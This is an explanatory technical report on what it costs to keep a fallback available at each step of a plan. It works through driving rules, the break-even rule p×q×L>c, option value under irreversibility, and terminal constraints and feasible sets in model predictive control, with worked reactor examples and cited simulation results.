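# What it costs to keep a fallback available at every step

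## What a fallback requirement is, and how to tell whether it is worth its cost

A fallback requirement is a rule that each part of a plan may go ahead only if a fallback will be available when that part ends. A fallback is an available course of action that would bring the system to an acceptable safe state if the main plan failed. Regulators require twin-engine airliners to stay within a set flying time of an airport where they could land on one engine. Designers of crewed rockets aim to meet such a rule by giving the crew a way to abort. Engineers who automate chemical plants often program the controller to end each of its plans in a region where it can hold the plant safely. Developers of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer one action at a time, now have to decide whether an agent must be able to undo its work before it continues. The rule usually has a cost in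 all these cases, and anyone who sets or judges such a rule needs a way to work out that cost and compare it with the protection the rule provides.

Driving on a country road is a simple example. Rule 126 in the Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, the official guidance for British road users, calls for a speed at which the driver can "stop well within the distance you can see to be clear". The fallback is to stop on road the driver can already see. A segment is the part of a plan that a planner carries out before stopping to check and plan again. For the driver, it is the short stretch between one look ahead and the next. Each segment must end at a recoverable endpoint, an end state from which a fallback still exists. Here, that means the car is slow enough, and the clear road long enough, for the car to stop. The requirement is most restrictive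 where the driver sees least. Rule 125 therefore lists bends and night driving among the reasons to slow down, and rule 146 gives the example of a blocked road beyond a blind bend.

How strict a fallback requirement is depends on the length of a segment, so a requirement that doesn't specify the length leaves its strictness open. For example, a driver overtaking on a two-lane road may have a few seconds in which they can neither stop safely nor pull back in. If a segment lasts one second, the requirement forbids the manoeuvre. If the whole manoeuvre counts as one segment, the requirement allows it wherever the driver can see enough clear road to finish, and the driver accepts a few seconds without a fallback.

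### Four forms of cost, and the baseline

Part of the cost of a fallback requirement is the options it rules out. The driver cannot overtake before the crest of a hill, for example, however slow the tractor in front. Another part is longer routes, as when the driver takes the main road to avoid a short lane full of blind bends. A third is equipment. Better headlights let the driver see further and better brakes shorten the stop, but someone has to buy them, and the car carries them on every trip, including the thousands on which nothing happens. The rest is the time and attention spent on checking and waiting, such as pausing at a blind junction or staying behind the tractor. One kind of cost can replace another. A haulage firm that buys better lights spends money on equipment to save time, and an estimate that counted only journey times would include the saving but miss the cost of the lights.

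Any figure for the cost of a fallback requirement needs a stated baseline, which should be the same system without the requirement. For a driver, that means the same car, driver and roads, with freedom to plan again without the rule. Suppose the rule makes a driver take two miles of bends at 30 mph, which takes four minutes. Without it, the driver would still slow down for grip and comfort, say to 40 mph, and would take three minutes, so the rule costs one minute. Using the national limit of 60 mph as the baseline would overstate the cost as two minutes. But if the rule also kept the driver from taking a shorter lane, comparing speeds on the longer road misses most of the cost.

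The written rule also doesn't show how people behave under it. *Blind haste*, an analysis of measured speeds, found more speeding in poorer light, at shorter sight distances and in fog. The effects were small, with each factor accounting for about 2% of the variation or less, and breaking the posted limit is not the same as driving too fast to stop within the visible road. Still, the direction is the opposite of what rule 125 calls for. *Effects of weather conditions, light conditions, and road lighting on vehicle speed* found no sign that drivers slowed down to compensate for darkness. When people ignore a requirement in the situations where it would constrain them, it has almost no cost or benefit there, so both should be estimated from observed behaviour.

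### The best plan on paper and the result obtained

Call the set of all plans open to a planner X, and let J(x) be the predicted cost of plan x. A fallback requirement strikes out some plans and leaves a smaller set S inside X. It follows at once that

min J(x) over S ≥ min J(x) over X,

because the cheapest plan in S was already in X. The two sides are equal when the best plan happened to satisfy the requirement anyway. On paper, then, a fallback requirement can cost nothing or it can cost something, and it can never help. This is true of every constraint on every planner, and people sometimes take it as proof that safety rules must reduce performance.

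The inequality compares the predicted costs of single plans, but a system's owner bears the cost of the whole run, and most planners never carry out a whole plan. Model predictive control (MPC), a widely used method of automatic control, is an example. *Stability and Performance Guarantees for MPC Algorithms without Terminal Constraints* (2011) describes its cycle. The controller measures the current state, computes the lowest-cost sequence of actions over a fixed number of steps ahead (the prediction horizon, N), applies only the first action, then measures and plans again. Engineers call the cost accumulated over the whole run the closed-loop performance. It is the sum of the costs of first steps from many different plans, so it may not be the lowest possible, even though each plan had the lowest predicted cost available when it was made.

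In MPC the fallback requirement is a terminal constraint: the last state of each plan must lie in a given safe set. A controller without one plans N steps ahead and ignores what follows. It may choose three low-cost steps that leave the plant in a state where the fourth must have a very high cost or where no permitted fourth step exists. The 2011 paper calls this running into a "dead end" and has to exclude it by assumption. A terminal constraint raises the predicted cost of each plan but can lower the cost of the actual run by keeping the controller away from such states.

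*Robust MPC with Zone Tracking* (2023) describes a simulation in which a terminal constraint improved a controller's performance. The controller adjusted a chemical reactor's cooling jacket to hold the temperature between 348 and 352 kelvin, without ever leaving the hard limits of 345 and 355, while wasting as little raw material as possible. With a horizon of three steps and no terminal constraint, it reached the most economical operating point but broke the hard limits badly on the way. The constrained controller stayed inside the limits and settled in significantly fewer steps. The researchers were testing a constrained controller of their own design on one simulated reactor, so the result shows that a constraint can improve performance, but not how often it does.

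The same study shows that this lesson can be taken too far. To guard against disturbances, the researchers also shrank the target zone by an adjustable margin and counted how often the reactor strayed outside the real zone after first settling into it. It strayed nine times at a margin setting of 0.3, four times at 0.5, twice at 0.6, and never from 0.7 upwards. The economic cost rose with the margin throughout, so in these runs, going past 0.7 added cost without preventing anything further.

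The effect of a terminal constraint seems to depend heavily on how far ahead the planner looks. In *A Convex Reformulation of the Robust Freeway Network Control Problem* (2018), a simulated motorway traffic controller that planned two minutes ahead met its worst-case bound with terminal conditions and did worse than that bound without them. When it planned at least five minutes ahead, the conditions made a negligible difference. The paper adds that nobody can say in advance exactly how long the horizon needs to be. In an example from *Dissipativity and optimal control* (2021), controllers with and without terminal conditions also performed almost identically at the chosen horizon.

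That last paper also distinguishes several measures of the result: the total cost over an unlimited run, the total over a fixed number of steps, and the long-run average per step. The same requirement can look costly by one measure and free by another. A fallback that costs 100 units once, during start-up, adds 100 to the total over the first 50 steps but nothing to the long-run average. Someone who reports that a requirement "costs nothing" should therefore say over what period.

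Paper and result are not wholly unconnected. Under suitable conditions on how the plan ends, the predicted cost of the first plan puts a ceiling on the cost of the run. *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (2026) proves a chain of this sort for a controller that puts a weight λ, of 1 or more, on the cost at the end of each plan:

best possible cost ≤ cost obtained ≤ cost of the first plan ≤ λ × best possible cost.

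With λ = 1.2, the run's cost is at most 20% above the lowest cost any controller could achieve. This bound assumes that the system behaves exactly as its model predicts, which real systems do not.

The other reason a constraint can help is that the planner's model may be wrong. A planner that picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost tends to pick one whose cost it has underestimated, because underestimating a plan's cost makes the plan more likely to be chosen. Suppose plan A has a predicted cost of 90 but a real cost of 110, because the model is poor in the region A passes through. Plan B stays in familiar territory with a fallback available, and has a predicted cost of 95 and a real cost of 97. A rule that forbids A raises the predicted cost by 5 but lowers the real cost by 13. In finance, investors who want the steadiest mix of shares have to estimate how share prices move together,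 and the errors in those estimates add up. Jagannathan and Ma showed in 2003 that a ban on short selling (selling borrowed shares) can reduce the risk of the resulting portfolio even where the ban is wrong in theory. *A Note on "Risk reduction in large portfolios"*, by Jagannathan, Ma and Zhang, restates the mechanism while correcting another of the 2003 proofs. The portfolio chosen under the ban is the same one an unconstrained investor would choose from an adjusted set of estimates, so the ban works as a correction to the data.

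A fallback requirement can still hurt performance. *Stability and Performance Guarantees for MPC Algorithms without Terminal Constraints* itself points out that this can happen when the safe set is too small, while Li, Karapetyan and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Bounds of Model Predictive Control*, report ways of choosing terminal conditions that cause "hardly any loss". The argument from the minimum doesn't settle whether the requirement helps or hurts performance in practice, so one has to measure the effect.

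### The break-even rule

Once there is a figure for the cost, the decision for a single segment needs three more numbers. Let p be the chance that the main plan fails on the segment and the fallback is needed, q the chance that the fallback works when called, L the loss that it averts, and c the cost of keeping it, with all four forms of cost included. Without a fallback the expected loss is p × L. With one, the planner pays c for certain and still suffers the loss when the fallback fails, which comes to c + p × (1 − q) × L. Subtracting one from the other gives the rule: keep the fallback when

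p × q × L > c.

Suppose a segment goes wrong once in 500 times, each failure loses $50, and a fallback that works nine times in ten costs two cents to keep. The fallback is worth 1/500 × 0.9 × $50, or nine cents, so the planner should keep it. If it worked only one time in ten, it would be worth one cent, and the planner should drop it. The table also includes a segment whose fallback costs $5.

| Chance needed (p) | Chance it works (q) | Loss averted (L) | Cost (c) | Worth (p × q × L) | Decision |
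|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/500 | 0.9 | $50 | $0.02 | $0.09 | keep |
| 1/500 | 0.1 | $50 | $0.02 | $0.01 | drop |
| 1/500 | 0.9 | $50 | $5 | $0.09 | drop |
| 1/500 | 0.9 | $10,000 | $5 | $18 | keep |

The $5 fallback becomes worth keeping once the loss passes about $2,800. The chance of failure is the same in the last two rows, so a rule based only on that chance will protect the wrong steps.

If the fallback in the second row can be repaired, dropping it is a poor choice. Raising q from 0.1 to 0.9 adds eight cents to the fallback's value, so any repair that costs less than eight cents a segment pays for itself. In practice, q is the number people most often take for granted. Brake's *New figures show Highway Code falls short on stopping distances* reports research in which drivers' average thinking time, the time before they touch the brake, was more than double the figure in the Code.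 Brake is a road-safety charity and was campaigning for longer official distances, but if the research is right, a driver who leaves exactly the official distance has a fallback that will often fail. The right value of q is the chance that the fallback works when the main plan has just failed, which can be lower than on a good day because the same wet road that causes the emergency also lengthens the stop.

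Most requirements apply to every segment alike, so large losses on a few segments can outweigh small gains on many. Suppose a job has 1,000 segments like the one in the first row, each gaining seven cents from its fallback, for a total of $70. If it also has ten segments like the one in the third row, each losing $4.91, a blanket requirement still comes out about $21 ahead. With twenty such segments it comes out $28 behind, although the fallback was worth keeping on 98% of the segments. Exempting those twenty would keep the whole $70, provided that somebody can identify them in advance, and the cost of identifying them belongs in c.

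The rule is old and has other names. Weather forecasters call it the cost-loss model, which *Predictability and economic value* traces back to Ångström in 1922. Palmer and Richardson write in *Decisions, decisions…!* that a user whose precaution costs a tenth of the loss should act when the forecast probability passes 0.1, which is the same rule with q set to 1. American lawyers know it from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In that case, a barge broke loose and sank when a tug's crew tried to move it while the man who should have been watching it was ashore. The fallback was having him on board, and its cost was his wages. Judge Learned Hand held that the owner's duty to take a precaution depends on its burden B, the probability P of the accident and the injury L. Casebriefs summarizes the test as whether B is less than P × L.

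### Paying to keep options open

Economists reached a related conclusion by studying the destruction of natural land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, showed that when a decision is irreversible, its benefits are uncertain, and the decision-maker will learn more later, there is an extra value in not committing yet. This holds even if the decision-maker does not dislike risk. A planner who replaces each uncertain quantity with its average and chooses on that basis will take the irreversible step too often. The OECD, in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, calls the extra amount quasi-option value and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

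Suppose a landowner can clear a wood and build on it. There is an even chance of gaining $100,000 and an even chance of losing $80,000 because the wood turns out to be worth more standing. Clearing gains $10,000 on average, so a landowner who considers only the average would clear it now. Now suppose that waiting a year costs $5,000 and reveals which outcome would occur. A landowner who waits will clear only if it would bring a gain, and so expects half of $100,000, minus the $5,000 cost of waiting, which is $45,000. If the landowner learned nothing by waiting, the expected gain would be $10,000 minus $5,000, or $5,000. Learning therefore adds $40,000 to the value of waiting.

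Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that this amount differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole. That value is $35,000 for the landowner, who with no chance of learning anything would have cleared at once for $10,000 instead of waiting for $5,000. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gave a simpler practical test, in which a firm should commit to an irreversible project only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information it would gain by waiting. The landowner should therefore clear now only if a year's delay would cost more than $40,000. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, extended the argument to business investment in general, most of which is hard to reverse and can be postponed.

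The break-even rule gives the same answer if p is the chance of wanting to go back for any reason, including that the plan went as intended but turned out to be a mistake. If the landowner could clear the wood now and restore it perfectly in a year, there would be a one-half chance of bad news that made them want to restore it. Restoration would always work and would avert a loss of $80,000, so the ability to restore is worth $40,000. A planner who counts only breakdowns in p undervalues recoverable endpoints, most of all where the planner is learning fastest.

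This does not justify keeping every option open. The 1974 result is solid for all-or-nothing choices, but it needs further conditions when the decision-maker can commit by degrees. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the result holds more widely than economists had recognised, but finds that it fails where people are very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later. A precaution can also be irreversible, as the OECD notes of spending on equipment that serves only one purpose. If a firm does not yet know how often it will need a costly backup system that has no other use, the argument for waiting applies to buying it.

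### Where the break-even rule fails

The rule needs a value for p, which may not be available for rare failures. When n independent segments have passed without a failure, a planner can rule out, with 95% confidence, only values of p above roughly 3/n. In the first row of the table, the fallback stops being worth its two cents when p falls below 1 in 2,250, so a planner would need about 6,750 clean segments to justify dropping it on the record alone. After 100 clean segments, p could be anywhere from zero to about 3%, and the fallback could be worth anywhere from nothing to $1.35. The arithmetic also assumes that later segments resemble earlier ones, which is doubtful for any system that is regularly upgraded or sent to new places. A planner without a value for p can instead work out the p at which the decision would flip and ask whether anyone has evidence that the true figure is lower.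 If nobody does, the planner keeps the fallback until the record is long enough.

Very large losses cause a different problem. Expected cost is a sensible guide for someone who repeats a gamble many times and can absorb each loss, but it misleads when a single loss would put them out of business. A firm that runs 1,000 segments with a 1 in 500 chance of ruin on each has about a 14% chance of getting through them all. With a fallback that works nine times in ten, its chance is about 82%. The per-segment figure p × q × L doesn't reflect that gap unless L includes everything the firm would have earned afterwards. When L is enormous, the result also depends almost entirely on p. Two planners who estimate p at one in a million and one in a billion will disagree a thousandfold about what the fallback is worth, usually with no data to settle it. For losses of this size, it makes more sense to set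 a limit on the acceptable chance of the loss first, and then look for the cheapest way to stay under it.

The rule also goes wrong when the person who bears c does not bear L, as when a speeding driver saves a minute and a pedestrian suffers the injury. The driver can apply the rule correctly and still drop a fallback worth far more than c. Under Hand's formula, the barge owner is liable for injury to others, so the owner's calculation includes all of L. A regulator who sets a fallback requirement must likewise count the full loss, whoever would suffer it.

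## Measuring how much a terminal constraint shrinks what a controller can do

The break-even rule requires a value for c, the cost of keeping the fallback. In MPC, an engineer can calculate much of c before the plant runs, because the model, the control limits and the terminal set are all written down. A terminal constraint can raise the cost of a run. It can also leave the controller with no plan, when no permitted sequence of actions reaches the terminal set in time. Comparing running costs does not capture this loss of range, which is often the larger cost.

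### One cycle of the controller

Consider a reactor whose state is a single number x, the deviation of its temperature from the target in degrees. If nobody intervenes, a deviation grows by a fifth every minute. A jacket around the reactor can heat or cool it by up to 1 degree a minute. Writing u for the jacket's effect and x⁺ for the deviation a minute later,

x⁺ = 1.2x + u, with |u| at most 1.

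The reactor's controller follows the usual MPC loop of measuring, planning, applying the first action and repeating, as Grüne describes in *Nominal Model Predictive Control*. Suppose it plans two minutes ahead, each plan must end at exactly zero, and the cost of a plan is the sum of x² + u² over its minutes.

If the measured deviation is 1, the lowest-cost plan that meets the constraint is to apply −0.85 and then −0.42, which takes the deviation to 0.35 and then to zero. The controller applies only the −0.85. A minute later it measures 0.35 and makes a new two-minute plan. Since this plan ends a minute later than the old one, the controller applies −0.30 instead of −0.42, and the deviation falls to 0.12. After another minute it is 0.04. The deviation keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, even though every plan ends there.

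### Why one valid plan guarantees the next

The terminal constraint ensures that the controller always has a valid plan. After it applies −0.85, the reactor is in exactly the state the model predicted, so the rest of the old plan is still valid. The remaining action, −0.42, brings the deviation to zero. To fill its two-minute horizon, the controller can add an action of zero, which keeps the deviation at zero. These two actions form a valid plan for the new cycle. The controller may find a better one, but it can always use this one. In this report's terms, the rest of the old plan is the fallback, and the state after each action is a recoverable endpoint.

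The argument works for any horizon and any terminal set that is control invariant, meaning that from every state in the set, some permitted action leads to a state in the set (Fink, 2021, *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control*). The single point zero qualifies, and so does the region |x| ≤ 2, because an action of −0.4 keeps a deviation of 2 at 2. The region |x| ≤ 6 doesn't qualify, since full cooling from 6 leads to 6.2. If the terminal set is control invariant and a plan exists at the start, a plan exists in every later cycle, a property called recursive feasibility.

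The proof requires only a valid plan in each cycle, not the best one. Chen and Allgöwer (1998), in *A Quasi-Infinite Horizon Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Scheme with Guaranteed Stability*, point out that the guarantee therefore still holds when the search runs out of time or finds a mediocre plan, as long as each search starts from the old plan with its safe extension.

Fink also simulates a failure without a terminal set. An object's position and speed may not exceed 10, and the controller can change its speed by at most 1 per step. The object starts at position 7.3, moving towards the limit at speed 10. The controller plans five steps of 0.05 seconds, in which the object can travel at most 2.5, so the first plan stays within the limit even with no braking. The controller finds valid plans for five cycles and then has none, because the object is too close to the limit to stop. With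 a terminal set, the same controller brakes as hard as it can from the start and stays inside the limit.

Recursive feasibility guarantees that a plan exists, but not that the plan is useful. Suppose the reactor's controller plans one minute ahead and must end within |x| ≤ 2. Its predicted cost is x² + u² for the current minute. It can change only u, so it chooses u = 0 whenever the constraint allows. From 0.8 the deviation drifts up to 2, and the controller then holds it there indefinitely with an action of −0.4. A fallback exists at every step, but bringing the temperature back would not lower the predicted cost. Köhler, Müller and Allgöwer (2023), in *Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation*, list the standard remedy, a terminal cost, which penalises the end state of each plan. They explain that the terminal set and terminal cost together approximate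 everything that happens after the horizon.

### Deriving the feasible set

The N-step feasible set contains every starting state from which some permitted sequence of N actions ends in the terminal set. *MPC book 2nd edition 4th printing* computes it backwards from the terminal set. The one-step set contains the states from which one permitted action leads into the terminal set, the two-step set contains those from which one permitted action leads into the one-step set, and so on.

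For the reactor, each of these sets is an interval around zero. Let b_N be the largest acceptable deviation with N steps left. From there, full cooling must bring the deviation exactly to b_(N−1), so

1.2 × b_N − 1 = b_(N−1), which gives b_N = (b_(N−1) + 1) / 1.2.

The bound rises towards 5 but never passes it. At a deviation of 5, full cooling gives 1.2 × 5 − 1 = 5, so the jacket can hold the temperature but can't bring it down. Above 5, the deviation grows whatever the controller does. *Model Predictive Control for setpoint tracking* (Limon, Ferramosca and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example in which the deviation doubles at each step and the limit is 1. If the deviation starts at 1, the controller can only keep it there by applying full control forever.

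Subtracting both sides of the formula from 5 shows how quickly the bound rises:

5 − b_N = (5 − b_(N−1)) / 1.2.

Each extra step divides the gap between the bound b_N and 5 by 1.2, so after N steps b_N = 5 − (5 − b_0) × 1.2⁻ᴺ. If the plan must end at zero, b_0 = 0 and the bound is 5(1 − 1.2⁻ᴺ). If it must end within |x| ≤ 2, b_0 = 2 and the bound is 5 − 3 × 1.2⁻ᴺ.

| Steps planned (N) | Bound, plan ends at zero | Share of 5 | Bound, plan ends within 2 | Share of 5 |
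|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 17% | 2.50 | 50% |
| 5 | 2.99 | 60% | 3.79 | 76% |
| 10 | 4.19 | 84% | 4.52 | 90% |
| 20 | 4.87 | 97% | 4.92 | 98% |

Replacing the terminal point with the terminal region triples the range at N = 1 and adds about one percentage point at N = 20. At every horizon, the region has the same effect as about 2.8 extra steps, because a controller that must end at zero needs about that many steps to bring a deviation of 2 down to zero. Brunner, Lazar and Allgöwer, in *Stabilizing Linear Model Predictive Control*, start from the general form of this trade-off, that a large terminal set gives a large feasible region without a long horizon. The next section covers designs that exploit it.

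The share of recoverable states that a controller can handle also depends on the growth rate. If an uncorrected deviation grows by a factor a each step, the recoverable limit is 1/(a − 1), and an N-step plan that must end at zero covers a share 1 − a⁻ᴺ of it. For a plant whose deviations grow by 2% a step, the limit is 50, but a 20-step plan covers 33% of that range, compared with 97% for the reactor. The slower plant is easier to control and has a higher feasible bound (about 16), but its controller has no feasible plan for two-thirds of the states from which the plant could recover, because it can't bring them to zero within 20 steps.

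### Which refused states count as a cost

The reactor can recover from deviations of up to 5 degrees. A controller that plans five minutes ahead and must end at zero can handle only deviations up to 2.99 degrees, because it has no plan that brings a larger one to zero in time. The constraint therefore excludes 40% of the recoverable range. If deviations could be as large as 10 degrees, the controller would be unable to handle 70% of the full range, but that figure overstates the constraint's effect. Most of that 70% lies above 5 degrees, where a controller without the constraint would fail too.

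The plant and the strength of its jacket set the limit of 5, and no controller can change it. *Set-based MPC for discrete-time LTI systems with maximal domain of attraction* (2019) makes the same point about linear systems in general, where the system and its constraints determine the largest range any controller can achieve. A longer horizon can recover states between 2.99 and 5, but recovering states above 5 requires a stronger jacket.

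A longer horizon requires more computation because each step adds another action for the computer to choose before the next cycle begins. It also lets the controller recover from larger deviations. A deviation of 3.5 is outside the five-minute set but inside the seven-minute one, whose bound is 3.60. The gap between the bound and 5 halves roughly every four steps, so every four extra steps add about half as much range as the previous four. To cover 99% of the recoverable range, the controller needs 26 steps if it must end at zero and 23 if it must end within 2.

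A change of target can also leave a plant outside the feasible set. Limon and colleagues simulate a controller that plans three steps ahead and must end each plan exactly at its target. From a given starting state, it can reach the original target in three steps, but when the target moves to the other side of the operating range, it has no feasible plan from that same state because three steps aren't enough. An engineer who measures the feasible set for only one target will miss this effect.

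### What a disturbance does to the feasible set

Now suppose that something outside the model, such as a change in the raw material, shifts the reactor's temperature by up to 0.2 degrees each minute. The argument for recursive feasibility no longer holds as stated, because the reactor is not at the temperature the plan predicted, and the rest of the old plan may miss the terminal set.

The recoverable range shrinks as well. In the worst case, the disturbance raises the temperature by 0.2 degrees every minute, which leaves only 0.8 of the jacket's cooling to reduce the deviation. The deviation now holds steady where 1.2x − 0.8 = x, at 4 instead of 5. A disturbance of 0.2 degrees reduces the range by one degree because the controller has to keep cooling in reserve for the same disturbance in every later minute.

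The controller can no longer be required to end at a single point, because the last disturbance arrives after the last action. It must instead end in a set that it can stay inside under any disturbance within the limits. *Safe Adaptive-Sampling Control via Robust M-Step Hold Model Predictive Control* (2026) shows that the choice of set determines the size of the safe operating region, and that the largest set gives the largest region. The region |x| ≤ 2 still qualifies. Replacing 1 with 0.8 in the formula lowers the bounds for 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps from 2.50, 3.79, 4.52 and 4.92 to 2.33, 3.20, 3.68 and 3.95.

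These figures assume that the controller, while planning, allows for the corrections it will make later. If it fixes all its actions in advance, the possible error after N steps is 1.2ᴺ − 1, which is 1.49 after five steps and 2.58 after seven. The terminal region extends 2 degrees either side of zero, so no plan of seven or more steps is guaranteed to end inside it, even from a deviation of zero, and the feasible set is empty.

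Engineers usually avoid this by reserving some of the control for a simple correction rule and planning with the rest. In the reactor, a rule that cancels each minute's error before it grows needs at most 0.24 degrees of the jacket's power, which leaves 0.76 for the plan. The error never exceeds 0.2, however long the plan. *System Level Disturbance Reachable Sets and their Application to Tube-based MPC* (2021) describes two widely used versions. In constraint tightening MPC, the safety margin starts at zero and grows along the plan as errors build up. The other applies the full long-run margin at every step.

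Engineers have to calculate the size of the margin, and a cautious calculation also shrinks the feasible region. *Explicit Bounds on the Hausdorff Distance for Truncated mRPI Sets* (2025) compares two ways of bounding the build-up of errors for the same simulated plant and the same disturbance of up to 0.05 per step. The feasible region extended 1.35 from the centre in each direction with the looser bound, and 1.88 by 1.57 with the tighter one. A rectangle with the larger dimensions has 62% more area, and the increase came entirely from the better estimate.

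The assumed size of the disturbance matters in the same way. If the real disturbance never exceeds 0.1, the reactor is recoverable up to 4.5, and a controller designed for 0.2 unnecessarily excludes the states between 4 and 4.5. Even if the disturbance can reach 0.2, a reactor at 4.5 may still be recoverable. Full cooling takes it to between 4.2 and 4.6, and if the disturbances average out, it will probably be below 4 within about four minutes. A controller that guarantees recovery in the worst case excludes such states. Whether it should depends on how likely a long run of unfavorable disturbances is and how much damage a runaway reactor would do.

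### A terminal point compared with a terminal region

Chen and Allgöwer compared the two kinds of terminal constraint in 1998. They simulated an unstable system with two state variables and a single control limited to ±2, and the controllers replanned every 0.1 time units. Controller A had to end each plan in a small ellipse around zero, included a terminal cost, and planned 1.5 time units ahead. Controller B had no terminal constraint or terminal cost. It was unstable with a horizon of 1.5, so it used 3.5, the shortest horizon they found to be stable by trial and error. Controller C had to end each plan at exactly zero (within a tolerance of 0.0001) and also planned 3.5 ahead. They ran each controller from six starting states for 10 time units and recorded the computing time in seconds.

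| Starting state | A: terminal region | B: no terminal constraint | C: terminal point |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.683, −0.864) | 859 | 1,521 | no plan |
| (−0.523, 0.744) | 818 | 1,492 | no plan |
| (0.808, 0.121) | 615 | 1,638 | no plan |
| (0.774, −0.222) | 570 | 1,522 | 5,729 |
| (0.292, 0.228) | 820 | 1,724 | no plan |
| (−0.08, −0.804) | 696 | 1,544 | 5,093 |

The terminal point left controller C with no plan from four of the six states, even though its horizon was more than twice as long as A's. Where C had a plan, computing it took seven to ten times as long as computing A's. B took about twice as long as A on average. The researchers plotted the paths of all three controllers from two starting states and saw "no big difference in control performance". In this experiment, the terminal constraint affected computing time and the range of states with a plan far more than the quality of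 control.

This plant made terminal points unusually hard to reach, however. Near zero, the control has almost no influence on the difference between the two state variables, which decays at its own pace. A plan that must bring both variables to zero by a deadline can do little to speed up that decay, whereas a plan that must only reach an ellipse can let the rest of the difference decay afterwards. This also explains why C had no plan from (0.292, 0.228), the starting state closest to zero. A plant without this feature would probably show a smaller gap.

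The table also gives little information about how much range controller A loses, because A had a plan from all six states. The researchers acknowledged that B "might be treated somewhat unfairly", since engineers have ways to reduce its computing time, and the simulations included no disturbances or model errors.

The size of the terminal region depended on how carefully the researchers calculated it. Their first formula gave a very small ellipse, and a numerical search found a valid one with 28 times the area. They also found that the region shrinks as the plant becomes more nonlinear, so a region has the least advantage over a point on strongly nonlinear plants.

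### Measuring the cost step by step

An engineer can measure the cost of a terminal constraint on a real controller in four steps.

1. **Find the states the constrained controller accepts.** For small linear systems, software can run the backwards calculation directly, as Fink does. Otherwise the engineer can test a sample of states. *A Simple Robust MPC for Linear Systems with Parametric and Additive Uncertainty* (2021) lays a 10 × 10 grid over the permitted states, checks whether a controller has a plan from each, and takes the outline of the points that pass. It compares two robust controllers this way and finds that one has a region 1.05 times as large as the other's but covers only 98% of it. Comparing only the sizes would have hidden the missing 2%.

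2. **Find the states the same controller handles without the constraint.** The engineer should simulate whole runs here, because having a plan means little when nothing restricts where the plan ends. The reactor's controller without a terminal constraint has a plan from any deviation, even 50. With a one-minute horizon it never acts at all, and the reactor runs away from every starting state except zero. With a two-minute horizon it recovers from every deviation below 5.

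3. **Remove the doomed states.** These are the states from which no controller could recover. For the reactor they start at 5. For larger systems the boundary is hard to find, and Chen and Allgöwer call it very difficult, "if not impossible", to find even the largest terminal region for a nonlinear plant. *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) works with a learned approximation of the safe set and concedes that its conditions for a guarantee can't be verified in practice. A workable substitute is to run the constrained controller offline with a very long horizon. At 40 steps, the reactor's terminal-point controller accepts 99.9% of the recoverable range.

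4. **Compare the closed-loop cost from the states that remain.** From a deviation of 1, the reactor's two-minute controller that must end at zero runs up a total cost of 1.96, against 2.13 without the constraint and 1.95 for the best possible controller. The constraint therefore lowers the running cost by about 8%, but it accepts deviations only up to 1.53 and so refuses 69% of the recoverable range. With a five-minute horizon, the running costs from a deviation of 1 are equal to two decimal places, and the constraint refuses 40% of the range.

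To price the refused range, the engineer needs to know how often the plant enters it. Suppose the reactor starts with a deviation between 2.99 and 5 once in 10,000 runs, and each time the operators must shut it down at a cost of $2,000. The five-minute constraint then costs 20 cents a run. In the break-even rule, c includes this amount, any difference in running cost and the price of the extra computing.

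## Ways to keep the fallback and pay less for it

The reactor's five-minute controller rejects 40% of the recoverable range because every plan has to end at zero. The guarantee requires only a valid plan that ends somewhere safe. Engineers have therefore either let a plan end at any safe resting state or planned the fallback separately, so that the main plan doesn't have to end safely.

### Ending at any safe resting state

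The jacket can hold any deviation x of up to 5 degrees steady by applying −0.2x, so the reactor can rest at any of these states, though zero is preferred. *On generalized terminal state constraints for model predictive control* (Fagiano and Teel, 2012) proposes a constraint that lets a plan end at any of these states.

From a deviation of 4.5, the five-minute controller has no plan that ends at zero, but it has one that ends at rest at 3.76, where the jacket can hold the temperature with three-quarters of its power. After a minute of full cooling, the deviation is 4.4 and the next plan can end at 3.51. The planned resting state keeps moving closer to zero, and after eight minutes of full cooling a plan can end there.

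Recursive feasibility still holds, because the controller can extend the old plan by repeating the holding action for one more minute. The feasible set grows because it now combines the N-step sets around every resting state, instead of including only the set around a fixed target. In the reactor, the bound for a five-minute plan rises from 2.99 to the full 5. The controller has to compute one more action per plan, the one that holds the system at its resting state.

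Fagiano and Teel measured the effect on a simulated system with two state variables and two controls. When plans could end at any resting state, three steps were enough to cover every starting state from which any controller could bring the system to zero. With a fixed end point, plans needed at least seven steps to do the same. With the free end point, the computer therefore had to choose 8 numbers in each cycle instead of 14.

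In another simulation, the controller had to swing a pendulum upright with a push too weak to lift it directly. It needed a horizon of 200 steps with a fixed target, but only 100 when it was free to choose the resting state. With the shorter horizon, the swing took about 12.5 seconds instead of 11, or about 14% longer.

A controller that can freely choose the resting state where its plan ends might choose a poor one. Fagiano and Teel prevent this by requiring each plan to end at a resting state with a cost no higher than the previous plan's, and by putting a weight on the cost of the end state. The plant itself never has to rest. In their simulation of a chemical reactor, every plan ended at a resting state, and the best of these states had a cost of 24 per step. The running reactor cycled between two mixtures and averaged 21.14, because the controller kept replanning before any plan reached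 its end.

The larger feasible set can come with a weaker fallback. Holding the example reactor at 4.9 degrees takes 98% of the jacket's power, and a disturbance of 0.2 degrees could push it past 5 within a minute. A plan should therefore end only at resting states that the operators could accept for as long as a repair takes. If they accept deviations of up to 3 degrees, the five-minute controller covers 84% of the recoverable range, still well above 60%.

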